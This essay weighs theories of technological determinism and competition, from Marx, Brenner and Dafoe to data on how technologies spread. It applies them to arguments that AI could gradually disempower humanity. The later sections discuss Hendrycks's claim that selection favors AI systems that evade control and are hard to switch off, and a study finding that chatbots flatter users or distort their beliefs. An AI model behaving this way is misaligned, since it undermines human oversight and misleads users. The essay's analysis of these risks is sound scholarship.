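Even a productive society that wins a war may not be able to reorganize the loser's economy. The rulers of a weaker society could voluntarily copy the stronger one's ownership structure, but Chibber doubts that many would dismantle the relations on which their own power depends. This is slightly too skeptical, since Prussia's government abolished serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon crushed its army, and Russia's did the same in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War. Still, landlords in both countries kept a great deal of land, and many peasants had to pay for what they received. Military pressure seems to have persuaded these rulers to change ownership only as much as they had to.

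In the end, Carling suggested only that competition gives history "a bias weaker than a tendency but considerably stronger than nothing at all". That seems about right for ownership, but the bias should be stronger for technology. A king can buy rifles and build a railway without giving up his estates, so technologies ought to spread between rival states more easily than forms of ownership do. This would be awkward for Cohen, who wanted to explain ownership.

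### Where market competition comes from

Robert Brenner's work creates a problem for any theory of history that relies on market competition. Marx's slower employers had to match the price of tenpence because they made their living by selling goods. A medieval peasant with secure rights to a plot of land could grow most of his own food, so a more efficient neighbor was no threat to him. His lord could raise his income by forcing his tenants to give him more, so he did not need to improve the farm.

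The sociologist Erik Olin Wright summarized the general idea as "what you have determines what you have to do". *History, Politics and Theory in the Great Divergence Debate and World History* (Murphy 2022) gives an example from Brenner's school. Peasants had good reason to want large families, because children would look after them in old age. But the children then divided the land into smaller plots, which lowered output per worker and, across many families, held back growth. Chibber adds that new methods are risky, so producers who don't have to innovate will usually protect what they have.

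English tenants, by contrast, had no secure right to their farms. They had to compete for leases, and a tenant whose costs were too high could lose his farm to someone who could pay more rent. Brenner argues that this is why English farmers kept looking for better methods. If he is right, particular property relations created the competition, so competition cannot explain how those relations first arose.

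Murphy accepts most of Brenner's history but thinks Cohen's theory can survive it. The peasants' caution would slow the growth of the productive forces but not remove the underlying tendency, and Brenner himself expected "significant, though varying amounts of technical progress" before capitalism. Davidson, a Marxist historian, replies to Brenner's school that Marx and Engels prioritized production over property. That may be correct about Marx and Engels, but it does not explain why a peasant with secure land would feel any pressure from the market.

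Brenner convincingly objects to using market competition to explain all of history. His objection doesn't undermine Marx's example for people who already depend on markets, as most people now do. It also applies less to military competition, since rulers were fighting each other long before there were capitalists.

### Dafoe's theory

In *On Technological Determinism* (*Science, Technology, & Human Values*, 2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could make some determinist claims true. His theory, which he called *military-economic adaptationism*, holds that military and economic competition can keep technology and the social arrangements around it on a fairly narrow path.

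The theory needs three conditions:

- Groups such as firms or states differ in the technologies they use or in how they organize people around them.
- Some of these combinations bring more wealth or military power than others.
- Competition is intense enough for the more successful combinations to spread, through growth, conquest or imitation, while groups that keep the others decline or change.

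If these conditions hold, technologies that add to wealth or power will tend to spread even where most people would rather do without them. Rival societies will come to use similar technologies where these matter for competition, however different their laws and beliefs were at first. People will be freest to choose where the choice has little effect on wealth or power, or where they have few serious rivals.

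Dafoe's theory includes *vicarious selection*, in which people adapt in advance to the competition they expect, so competition can shape their choices before anyone goes bankrupt or loses a war. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, Japan's leaders built railways, shipyards and a conscript army. No foreign power had conquered Japan, but its leaders could see what had happened to other countries in Asia.

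Vicarious selection makes the theory apply to many more cases, because states rarely disappear and sensible managers try to act before their firms fail. But it works only as well as people's predictions. In 1960 many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was. People may adapt to a mistaken belief about competition for years before events correct it.

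Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, because they often study technology at different scales. A historian who studies one factory closely will find engineers, managers and unions arguing over real alternatives. Someone who compares industrial countries over a century will find that nearly all of them adopted railways, electricity and automatic machine tools. The factories at Kongsberg and Lynn had both bought numerically controlled machines, although only the operators at Kongsberg could rewrite their programs.

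The general path may be wider than it looks, however. In *No True Scotland*, the Substack writer criticalmaas collects surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies, and argues from them that technology has more workable branches than we would naively assume. For example, people in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but seem not to have used carts. Neither they nor their neighbors had animals to pull carts. Cases like this fit Dafoe's theory fairly well, because societies isolated from each other are under little pressure to converge. They are a problem only for the view that technology follows one path everywhere.

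Similar outcomes in different countries also do not prove that competition caused them. Countries may have adopted electric light because it was better than gas and their people wanted it. Competition is a distinctive explanation mainly when people adopt something they would have rejected if their rivals had also rejected it.

### How fast selection works

A simple model shows how much the size of a technology's advantage matters. Suppose that some firms in an industry have adopted a technology and others have not, and that the adopters grow faster by *s* a year. If *s* is 0.05, the adopters grow about five percentage points faster each year.

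Let *p* be the adopters' share of the industry. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the size of the adopters divided by the size of everyone else. This ratio grows at the rate *s*, so its natural logarithm, known as the *log-odds*, rises by *s* each year:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) after *t* years = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) at the start + *st*

The log-odds are about −4.6 when adopters have 1 percent of the industry and about +4.6 when they have 99 percent. Growing from 1 to 99 percent therefore takes about 9.2/*s* years, which is 184 years if *s* = 0.05 and about 18 years if *s* = 0.5.

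The technology spreads slowly at first. With *s* = 0.05, the adopters have only 11 percent of the industry after 50 years, but they reach half of it after another 42. An observer in the fiftieth year could easily conclude that the technology had failed.

If adopters have to pay a cost, such as a tax or a license fee, that reduces their growth by *c* a year, their advantage becomes *s* − *c*. If *c* is larger than *s*, selection reverses and their share shrinks. The table gives the time needed for their share to grow from 1 percent to 99 percent when *c* = 0 and when *c* = 0.03.

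| Advantage *s* | No cost | Cost *c* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 years | 20 years |
| 0.05 | 184 years | 460 years |
| 0.005 | 1,838 years | never, since adopters lose ground |

A penalty that stops a technology with a very small advantage barely delays one with a very large advantage. Anyone who claims that competition makes a technology unavoidable therefore needs to estimate its advantage, *s*, and any penalties that people could realistically impose on it.

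The model also clarifies Dafoe's point about scale. People have room to choose when *s* is small, and small advantages are probably more common among the details of how a factory uses a machine than in the decision to automate at all. If two ways of organizing machinists differ by 0.001 in annual growth, competition would take about 9,200 years to replace one with the other, and a strike or a new manager will settle the matter long before then. The choice may still matter enormously to the machinists. But competition can constrain some shop-floor decisions too. If locking the controls made a factory much more profitable, factories that left them open would soon come under pressure.

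### What the model leaves out

In the model, *s* is fixed, but technologies usually improve as people use them. The first numerically controlled machines were out of action most of the time, so their early advantage was probably negative for anyone who had to pay for them. Competition alone might have eliminated them before they became useful. Competition can therefore eliminate a technology that would have won later, and a government can change the result by paying for the early years.

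A technology's advantage may also depend on how many others already use it. Railway companies benefit from using the same width of track as their neighbors, because trains can then run from one line to the next. In Britain in the 1840s, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's wide track performed better in speed trials, but the narrower track already covered far more miles. Parliament made the narrower track the standard for most new lines, and the last wide lines closed in 1892. In a case like this, competition pushes everyone towards one design, but an early accident or a powerful customer may decide which one. The model leaves out this effect, which is its most serious omission for anyone who wants to use it to defend determinism. The effect also leaves room for Noble's view that record-playback lost partly because hardly anyone kept working on it.

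Other omissions make selection too slow in the model. Its firms never change their methods, so a technology spreads only as the firms using it grow. In Marx's example, the slower employers copy the new method as soon as it threatens their profits, which can take much less time than driving them out of business.

A group can also keep growing while its share of the total shrinks. If adopters grow by 7 percent a year and everyone else by 2 percent, the others eventually have a tiny share but are still larger every year. A village of traditional potters might be content with this. A shrinking share is more dangerous for a state, whose security depends on its strength relative to its neighbors, and for a firm whose market has stopped growing.

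### Evidence from two centuries of rivalry

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology. They note that most countries get most of their technology from abroad and that adopting it nearly always leaves someone worse off. Established industries lobby governments to block new ones. Leaders who feel safe may give in, but leaders who expect a dispute with a rival of similar strength have more reason to refuse. The industries also have less reason to resist in that case, because they too would suffer if their country lost the dispute.

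Milner and Solstad collected figures on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country they measured the yearly growth in each technology's use per person. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country did not appear backward for sending fewer telegrams after it got telephones.

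They measured competition by how evenly power was spread among states. Their score combines each state's share of the world's people, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. A low score means no small group of states dominates. Wars and military disputes were more common when the score was low, which supports using it as a measure of competition.

Technology spread faster in those periods. At the average level of concentration, use per person grew by 4.26 percent a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, the expected rate was 5.6 percent, or about 31 percent faster. That difference would cut the time a country takes to double its use of a technology from about 16 years to about 12. The effect was larger than those of civil war, war between states, or a similar-sized change in how democratic a country was.

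Two further results support their explanation. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are unlikely to help a country resist an attack, the effect grew by about 20 percent. Past changes in the concentration of power also helped predict later changes in the adoption of technology, but not the other way around. This makes it less likely that adoption was causing the changes in concentration, at least over a few years.

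The evidence is still weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main analysis has more than 82,000 observations, but every country has the same concentration score in any given year, so there are only 188 years to compare. Concentration also changes slowly, so most of the information comes from a few long swings. Something else that changed during those swings could have affected both power and technology. In the yearly analysis, for instance, accounting for the spread of democracy reduces the estimated effect of concentration by about a third.

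Milner and Solstad also describe Sweden, where parliament had spent more than 25 years debating and rejecting state funding for railways. Private attempts to build them had failed, large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, just before parliament met, and parliament soon approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on building them.

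The timing is persuasive, because people had known for about two decades that railways could be useful in war, but the danger had increased. Sweden did not fight in the war, so this is a good example of vicarious selection. The general balance of power is less clearly responsible. The concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which on Milner and Solstad's estimates would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. A major war between Russia and its rivals probably worried the Swedes much more than this shift did.

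The study supports Dafoe's claim that military competition makes governments adopt technology they would otherwise resist. It does not test whether competition keeps technology on a narrow path, because Milner and Solstad measured how fast countries adopted 20 successful technologies, not whether other designs might have served as well. They also did not set out to explain why some countries adopted technology faster than others, or to show that the faster ones did better. Sweden's rivals may have given its government a reason to build railways, but the government still had to decide who would own the lines and where they would run.

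### Is selection a useful explanation?

In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, Bagg accepts for the sake of argument that selection explains every social practice that social scientists want to understand, but he doubts that knowing this would help them much. A biologist who wants to know why an animal has some trait can start with a short list of likely pressures, such as finding food, avoiding predators and attracting mates. A social practice may spread for far more reasons. People may copy it because it is profitable, because a famous person does it, or because everyone else does.

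It is also hard to find out which pressure matters most, because researchers cannot assign religions or economic systems to societies at random. And when there is good evidence for a selective explanation, Bagg thinks, it is usually something we already knew. For example, we can see without Darwin's theory that irrigation helped the Sumerians to produce more food and so grow faster than their rivals.

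Bagg applies the same argument to markets. If a machine makes more goods at lower cost, companies that use it will attract investment and other companies will buy it too. An ordinary economist would predict this without mentioning selection. The idea of selection is more useful when nobody knows why some firms do well. Their managers may have inherited efficient habits by luck, although the idea does not show which habits those were.

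Dafoe's theory avoids part of this criticism because it names its two pressures in advance. It also makes the non-obvious claim that competition can lead people to adopt technologies they would collectively prefer to avoid. However, wealth and military power are such broad categories that almost any technology that spread can look as if it must have added to one of them. The explanation is circular if the only evidence that a technology was more competitive is that it spread.

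The explanation is circular unless someone measures a technology's advantage separately from its success. Marx's example avoids this problem, since anyone who knows that one method costs 8½ pence and the other 11 can predict which will spread. Nobody seems to have such figures for numerical control and record-playback.

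## The AI disempowerment argument, premise by premise

Dafoe's theory concerns rivals who adopt technologies to strengthen themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to a technology that could replace the rivals' own workers, officials and managers. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through many ordinary decisions to use AI, without a sudden leap in its abilities and without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has five main premises:

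1. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including making decisions.
2. Firms and states that keep people in charge will lose ground to those that hand decisions to AI.
3. Economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people's work and cooperation.
4. When one of these systems stops serving people, the damage spreads to the others.
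5. Past some point, people will have no means of winning their influence back.

They conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, and perhaps die out.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think people keep institutions serving their interests in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. Institutions also depend on people's work, which gives those in charge a reason to look after people even when nobody is pressing them to. Kulveit and colleagues call this tendency *implicit alignment*. They consider it more important than deliberate pressure, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

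An office worker can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because an employer needs her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60 percent of output went to labor for more than a century. If AI did the office worker's job, her wages would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would have less reason to sell what she wants. She might still live comfortably on shares or government payments while her influence over the economy shrank. In the worst case, AI companies would outbid her for land and energy, and she could not afford necessities.

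One difficulty for the argument is that AI companies have human owners. If AI replaced every employee, shareholders could still spend the profits on things that people want, although far fewer people would have a say. That would be a terrible loss for most of humanity, but humans would still be in control. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to supervise it. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that wealth does not guarantee lasting power, but in this case power passed from one group of humans to another.

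Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey most laws without coercion. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in thinking that this dependence made governments more responsive to their citizens. For instance, a government that needs educated workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. They compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a *rentier state*, which gets much of its revenue from oil or another resource. Such a government has less reason to listen to its citizens because it does not need to tax them, and it can use the resource revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal.

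The comparison is useful, but oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions that developed while a government depended on its citizens can apparently survive for at least half a century after that dependence weakens. However, Norway still needs Norwegian soldiers, officials and taxpayers. AI could make all of them unnecessary at once, and no oil state has been in that situation.

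Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and customs that compete to spread from person to person. Harmful ideas could always spread, but one that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI weakens this limit if it can produce and pass on ideas by itself. Their early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users published their conversations with it, and these became part of the text on which companies train later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in another company's model. But Sydney spread mainly because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can function without people.

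The premise about implicit alignment also needs a qualification, because people whose work is needed do not always gain influence from it. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved people, whose work earned them neither votes nor legal protection. People gain influence from their work when they can withhold it, which usually takes organization and some legal freedom. People can also have influence without working much. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and governments pay them pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments still depend on younger workers who expect pensions of their own. The premise is probably true in the weaker form that people's work gives them leverage, which they can use to win rights that last for some time after the leverage is gone.

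### Replacing workers and replacing managers

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. A person still had to decide which sums a calculator should do, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such decisions too. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers that run it, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Students who expect AI to take over a profession may stop training for it, leaving employers fewer people to hire.

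Anthropic's research on its chatbot, Claude, is an example of how much work an AI developer can already delegate to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations. One Claude model screened the conversations, and another rated them and summarized the patterns. At five minutes per conversation, one person would have needed about 60 years of full-time work to read them all. The researchers still kept most of the authority, since they chose the question, wrote the definitions and interpreted the results.

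Figures on how much work AI does at the companies that develop it therefore support the premise about substitution better than the premise about control. They are also a poor guide to other industries, because these companies have unusually good access to AI, employ people who know how to use it, and do a lot of programming, which computers can often check automatically.

Labor's share of national income covers the whole economy, but it is hard to interpret. A large and lasting fall would be good evidence that money had stopped flowing to workers, while a small one could have other causes, such as higher profits for companies with little competition. A steady share would not refute the argument. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it has taken over all of them. Labor's share also doesn't measure who makes the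 decisions, since a company could keep paying managers who approve whatever an AI system recommends. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

"Gradual Disempowerment" says that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, but it does not estimate how large. In the simple model of selection, a small disadvantage could take centuries to matter. Suppose a retailer's AI system can compare and accept 600 suppliers' offers an hour. A manager who spends ten minutes checking each offer can approve only six an hour, so a rival that lets its AI sign contracts will be 100 times faster. But if the manager checks only the one or two largest contracts each week, the disadvantage almost disappears.

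Competition is therefore likely to eliminate routine human approval, but it puts much less pressure on a board's right to decide what the company should do. The same is true of states. Waiting for human approval might be fatal in missile defense, but hardly ever in setting pension ages. Still, a board or cabinet that depends on AI for every forecast and for the list of options may have little real influence. Kulveit and colleagues' strongest argument is that people would lose the ability to judge even if they kept the right to decide.

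### Spreading and becoming permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the institutions people still control to repair the others would only move the problem from one institution to another. If AI took most jobs, for example, voters could make the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for that income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies could also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

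But tobacco companies eventually lost much of this influence. Medical evidence changed public attitudes, governments restricted advertising and raised taxes, and smoking fell sharply in many rich countries. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the links between institutions are neutral, so improvements can spread through them as well as damage. To show that damage will usually spread more than improvements, they must also claim that every institution faces similar incentives to replace people. The premise about spreading therefore supports their argument mainly when the premise about competition is already true.

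The claim that the loss will be permanent has the least evidence behind it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People have often regained lost influence. Portugal had been a dictatorship for almost 50 years when army officers overthrew the government in 1974. The government could not find enough soldiers willing to defend it.

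Kulveit and colleagues would say that AI could prevent this kind of recovery, since an automated army has no officers who might change sides. They are right that such cases cannot reassure us about a fully automated state, but the cases also do not show that such a state would last forever, and none exists to study. *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes most limits on AI as stopgaps, because companies and countries that accept them may fall behind. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and this objection is part of the charge that they are determinist.

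### What competition selects

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also starts from competition between companies and between militaries, but argues that AI systems themselves meet the conditions for natural selection. The systems differ because users adapt them to different tasks. New versions resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data. Some versions spread more than others because people copy what works.

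Hendrycks expects this process to favor some dangerous traits. An AI system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it may earn more for its owner. A system built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than a standalone one, so it is more likely to survive. New versions of AI could appear in hours or minutes, so changes that take thousands of years in animals might happen very quickly.

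The two arguments therefore disagree about what is competing.

| Argument | What competes | What gives an advantage | What loses ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues on the economy | Firms | Giving work and decisions to AI | Firms that keep people in charge |
| Kulveit and colleagues on the state | States | Using AI for defense, planning and administration | States that rely on people |
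| Kulveit and colleagues on culture | Ideas and customs | Being easy for AI to produce and pass on | Ideas that need people to spread them |
| Hendrycks | AI systems | Being useful or seeming so, and being hard to switch off | AI systems with stricter limits |

Hendrycks calls the winning AI systems "selfish", but he uses the word broadly, for any behavior that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An AI system that does a job so well that it replaces a human worker counts as selfish. So the prediction that selfish systems will spread is partly a prediction that useful ones will, which is hard to deny. The worrying prediction, that they will also evade control, needs separate support.

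Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on this prediction. In their scenario, people could lose their influence because the owners of AI systems compete with each other, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. Reliable methods for making AI obedient would therefore remove little of this danger, though they would remove most of the danger Hendrycks describes.

### Breeding AI

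The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that AI developers are more like dog breeders than like nature. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies. They usually exclude dogs that attack people, and many breeds have become gentle as a result. Similarly, developers decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw. OpenAI's GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Breeding meets Hendrycks's three conditions, but which traits it favors depends on what the breeders want. (They may want something dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could do much the same with AI.)

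Hendrycks anticipated the objection and replied that developers are not free to select whatever they like. If one company trains its AI to be cautious and customers prefer a rival's bolder product, the cautious company has to make its AI bolder or lose business. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers' good intentions will be enough. But it does not show that the market rewards selfishness, because customers generally also want AI that follows their instructions.

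In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. But they think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting, because breeding cows for milk did not make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might. They add that anyone can copy and modify an AI model once its developer publishes it, so no single breeder is in charge.

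Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is a weak example, since a chess program can only choose moves. Boudry has a better answer to the point about many breeders, which is that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders, and their different aims produced different breeds instead of one dangerous type. Boudry also discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the system keeps the promising versions. Even in that system, people chose the programming tests that largely decide which versions survive.

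Both sides agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks such systems will probably appear at some point. Attempts to delete them would favor the ones hardest to delete, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long contest like the one against computer viruses, not a human defeat. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious harm. This principle is a reason to prepare for such systems, but not evidence that they are close.

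The breeding objection is fairly strong against Hendrycks's argument but very weak against that of Kulveit and colleagues, because an obedient AI system is an even better substitute for an employee than a disobedient one. AI systems could replace people without being selfish, as tractors replaced horses on farms.

### What chatbot conversations show

Sharma and colleagues' study is the first large attempt to measure disempowerment in real conversations with AI. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the study, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to write a public comment on plans to clear a forest, and send it without noticing that it misstates their view.

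A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe in conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. About one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, usually because Claude agreed too readily with what the user believed. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

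About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs that users had acted on a distorted view of reality in 0.048 percent of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may not go back to tell the chatbot.

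The AI ratings were reasonably accurate but not precise. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because of changes in Claude, in the kind of people who left ratings, or in how much they trusted it. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. This matters for the argument about breeding, because a developer who trains AI on users' approval could unintentionally select for flattery, even if the AI is not selfish.

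The study provides little evidence about whether people are losing influence over institutions. If a company used Claude to replace its purchasing department, the conversations would probably look harmless. Software work, which AI can readily take over, made up about 40 percent of the conversations and had very low rates of disempowerment potential. Low rates are therefore no reason to dismiss Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and high rates would not have confirmed it. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection, which they did not test: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

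They did find people handing over personal decisions when no competitor was forcing them to. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, sent its words almost unchanged, and came back for the next message.

### Disempowerment without competition

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how this could happen with an AI system that can only give advice. The system gains control as its user stops questioning its answers, so a test showing that no single answer can do much harm will miss the danger. Besides competition, *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists delegation, deployment choices, and badly specified goals as ways other writers think people could lose control.

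*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives the most detailed alternative. Sahoo imagines a world where AI has human-level general ability and decides which news people see. The AI promotes whatever holds their attention, so government officials spend time and money on visible crises and neglect slower problems. Experts in prevention leave or move to emergency work. Human judgment starts to look slow and expensive, so officials delegate more decisions to AI and get even less practice at making them.

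Sahoo's model represents people's ability to question and change AI decisions by a number, *C*. If *D* is the share of decisions that a government delegates to AI, then:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09)

The 0.09 applies only when people are not using their ability. Sahoo bases both figures on studies of organizations that lost knowledge or skills. A government that delegated everything would lose 17 percent of its remaining ability every year, and more than half of it within four years. In Sahoo's simulations, human ability falls too low to recover after 15 to 20 years. Standard remedies, such as formal procedures for challenging AI decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. (A chart in the same paper puts the delay at the low end of that range.)

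These dates deserve little confidence. In the equation, human ability can fall or stay the same but never rise, so much of the permanence it is supposed to explain is built in. Real organizations sometimes deliberately recover lost skills. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

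But the argument can work without competition between firms or states, as it does in the model, whose equations contain no rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also allow for this. Their six-claim summary of the argument does not mention such competition, and they list other reasons for using AI. A dictator with no foreign enemies might still prefer AI officials to human ones because the AIs would not take bribes or build their own followings.

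People could therefore lose influence without competition, but competition makes the loss much harder to stop. If the cause is shortsightedness, a government that recognizes the danger can act alone. Sahoo proposes, for instance, protecting the budgets of agencies that work on prevention and requiring people to deliberate over important decisions. These measures would make government slower and more expensive. A country could accept that if it had no serious rivals, but otherwise it might fall behind. So Kulveit and colleagues need the premise about competition mainly to explain why people would continue on this course after seeing where it led.

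### What gave machinists their leverage

The historians of work described people, such as the operators at Kongsberg, who did see where a technology was leading and had some success in changing how employers used it. Their success depended on production still needing machinists, which Noble could take for granted. Even with numerical control, somebody had to notice a worn cutter or a faulty program before it ruined the part. This was implicit alignment within a single factory, because managers could not make good parts without the machinists and so had to take some account of their wishes.

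If AI can replace people in almost every role, this leverage disappears. An AI system that can detect the worn cutter, correct the program and schedule the repair leaves the machinist with nothing to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose their bargaining power for this reason. The workers could still object to the design, and they might be right that another would serve them better, but a strike would cost the company very little.

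Until then, automation may give some workers more leverage. If AI does 95 percent of the work in a factory and ten technicians do the rest, those ten can stop all production by walking out. They would have more leverage than most machinists had in the 1950s, until the company could automate the remaining 5 percent.

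## Whether the AI argument is technological determinism

Those ten technicians would still have to decide to walk out. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that predictions of gradual disempowerment leave out such decisions. He calls the predictions technologically deterministic, partly because they start from progress in AI and treat society mainly as something that this progress acts on.

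### Jedlička's criticisms

Kulveit and colleagues describe several limits on harm, such as strikes, elections and the fear of revolt, and argue that AI would weaken each of them. So Jedlička isn't quite right to say that they count only the effects of AI that make disempowerment worse, and none that would slow it down. But they say little about limits that could get stronger as the damage grows. If AI put a million people out of work, those people would lose the power to strike but gain a reason to vote for restrictions on AI.

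Jedlička also objects that people in these scenarios mostly look on while they lose control. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer "Not necessarily." They expect discontent, but think a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could stop unrest before it spread. But such a government would already have automated much of its police and army. Until then, it would still depend on human officers, who can refuse orders. There could be years in which people saw what was happening and still had the means to resist, and *Gradual Disempowerment* barely discusses how they would use those means.

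This gap is the best support for Jedlička's complaint that the scenarios neglect organized conflict. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy to it. He adds that many workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier victims of automation. Kulveit and colleagues describe only one side of such a conflict, the companies that lobby against regulation and try to shape public opinion.

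Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that conflict will happen than that it will change the outcome. When the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway. Farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots of the early 1830s had somewhat more success, because farmers in many districts were slow to replace the machines. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at.

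Finally, he criticizes the scenarios for assuming that AI will spread fairly uniformly around the world. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt it at different speeds because their laws and welfare systems differ. Kulveit and colleagues do say that disempowerment would be global, but they also discuss countries that give up some of AI's economic benefits to keep people in control. They fear that the most powerful economies would then belong to the states whose people had lost the most influence.

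Different speeds of adoption are part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because selection requires differences between countries. Uneven adoption is a problem for the argument only if slower countries can stay slow without being outcompeted. Jedlička suggests that Europe's labor and welfare laws would soften the shock of lost jobs, which may be true, but a country can look after its unemployed well and still fall behind its rivals.

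Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an upheaval interrupted them. He shows that Kulveit and colleagues should say more about the transition, but not that they are wrong about its outcome.

### A case for accepting determinism

Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, embraces the position Jedlička criticizes. Its founders argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil 2025) that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers can only delay it. They conclude that the only real choice about full automation is whether to hasten it or wait for somebody else to bring it about.

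Part of their evidence is that inventors often reach the same result independently, which Heilbroner also pointed out in 1967. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design.

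Many discoveries have been made independently by more than one person. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 cases in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton also noticed that people had been independently discovering this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century. But these counts don't show how common independent discovery is. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy tentatively estimates that 2 or 3 percent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that an invention has about an 8 percent chance of being made again within a decade. Clancy adds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas we know will be big, but not for the rest.

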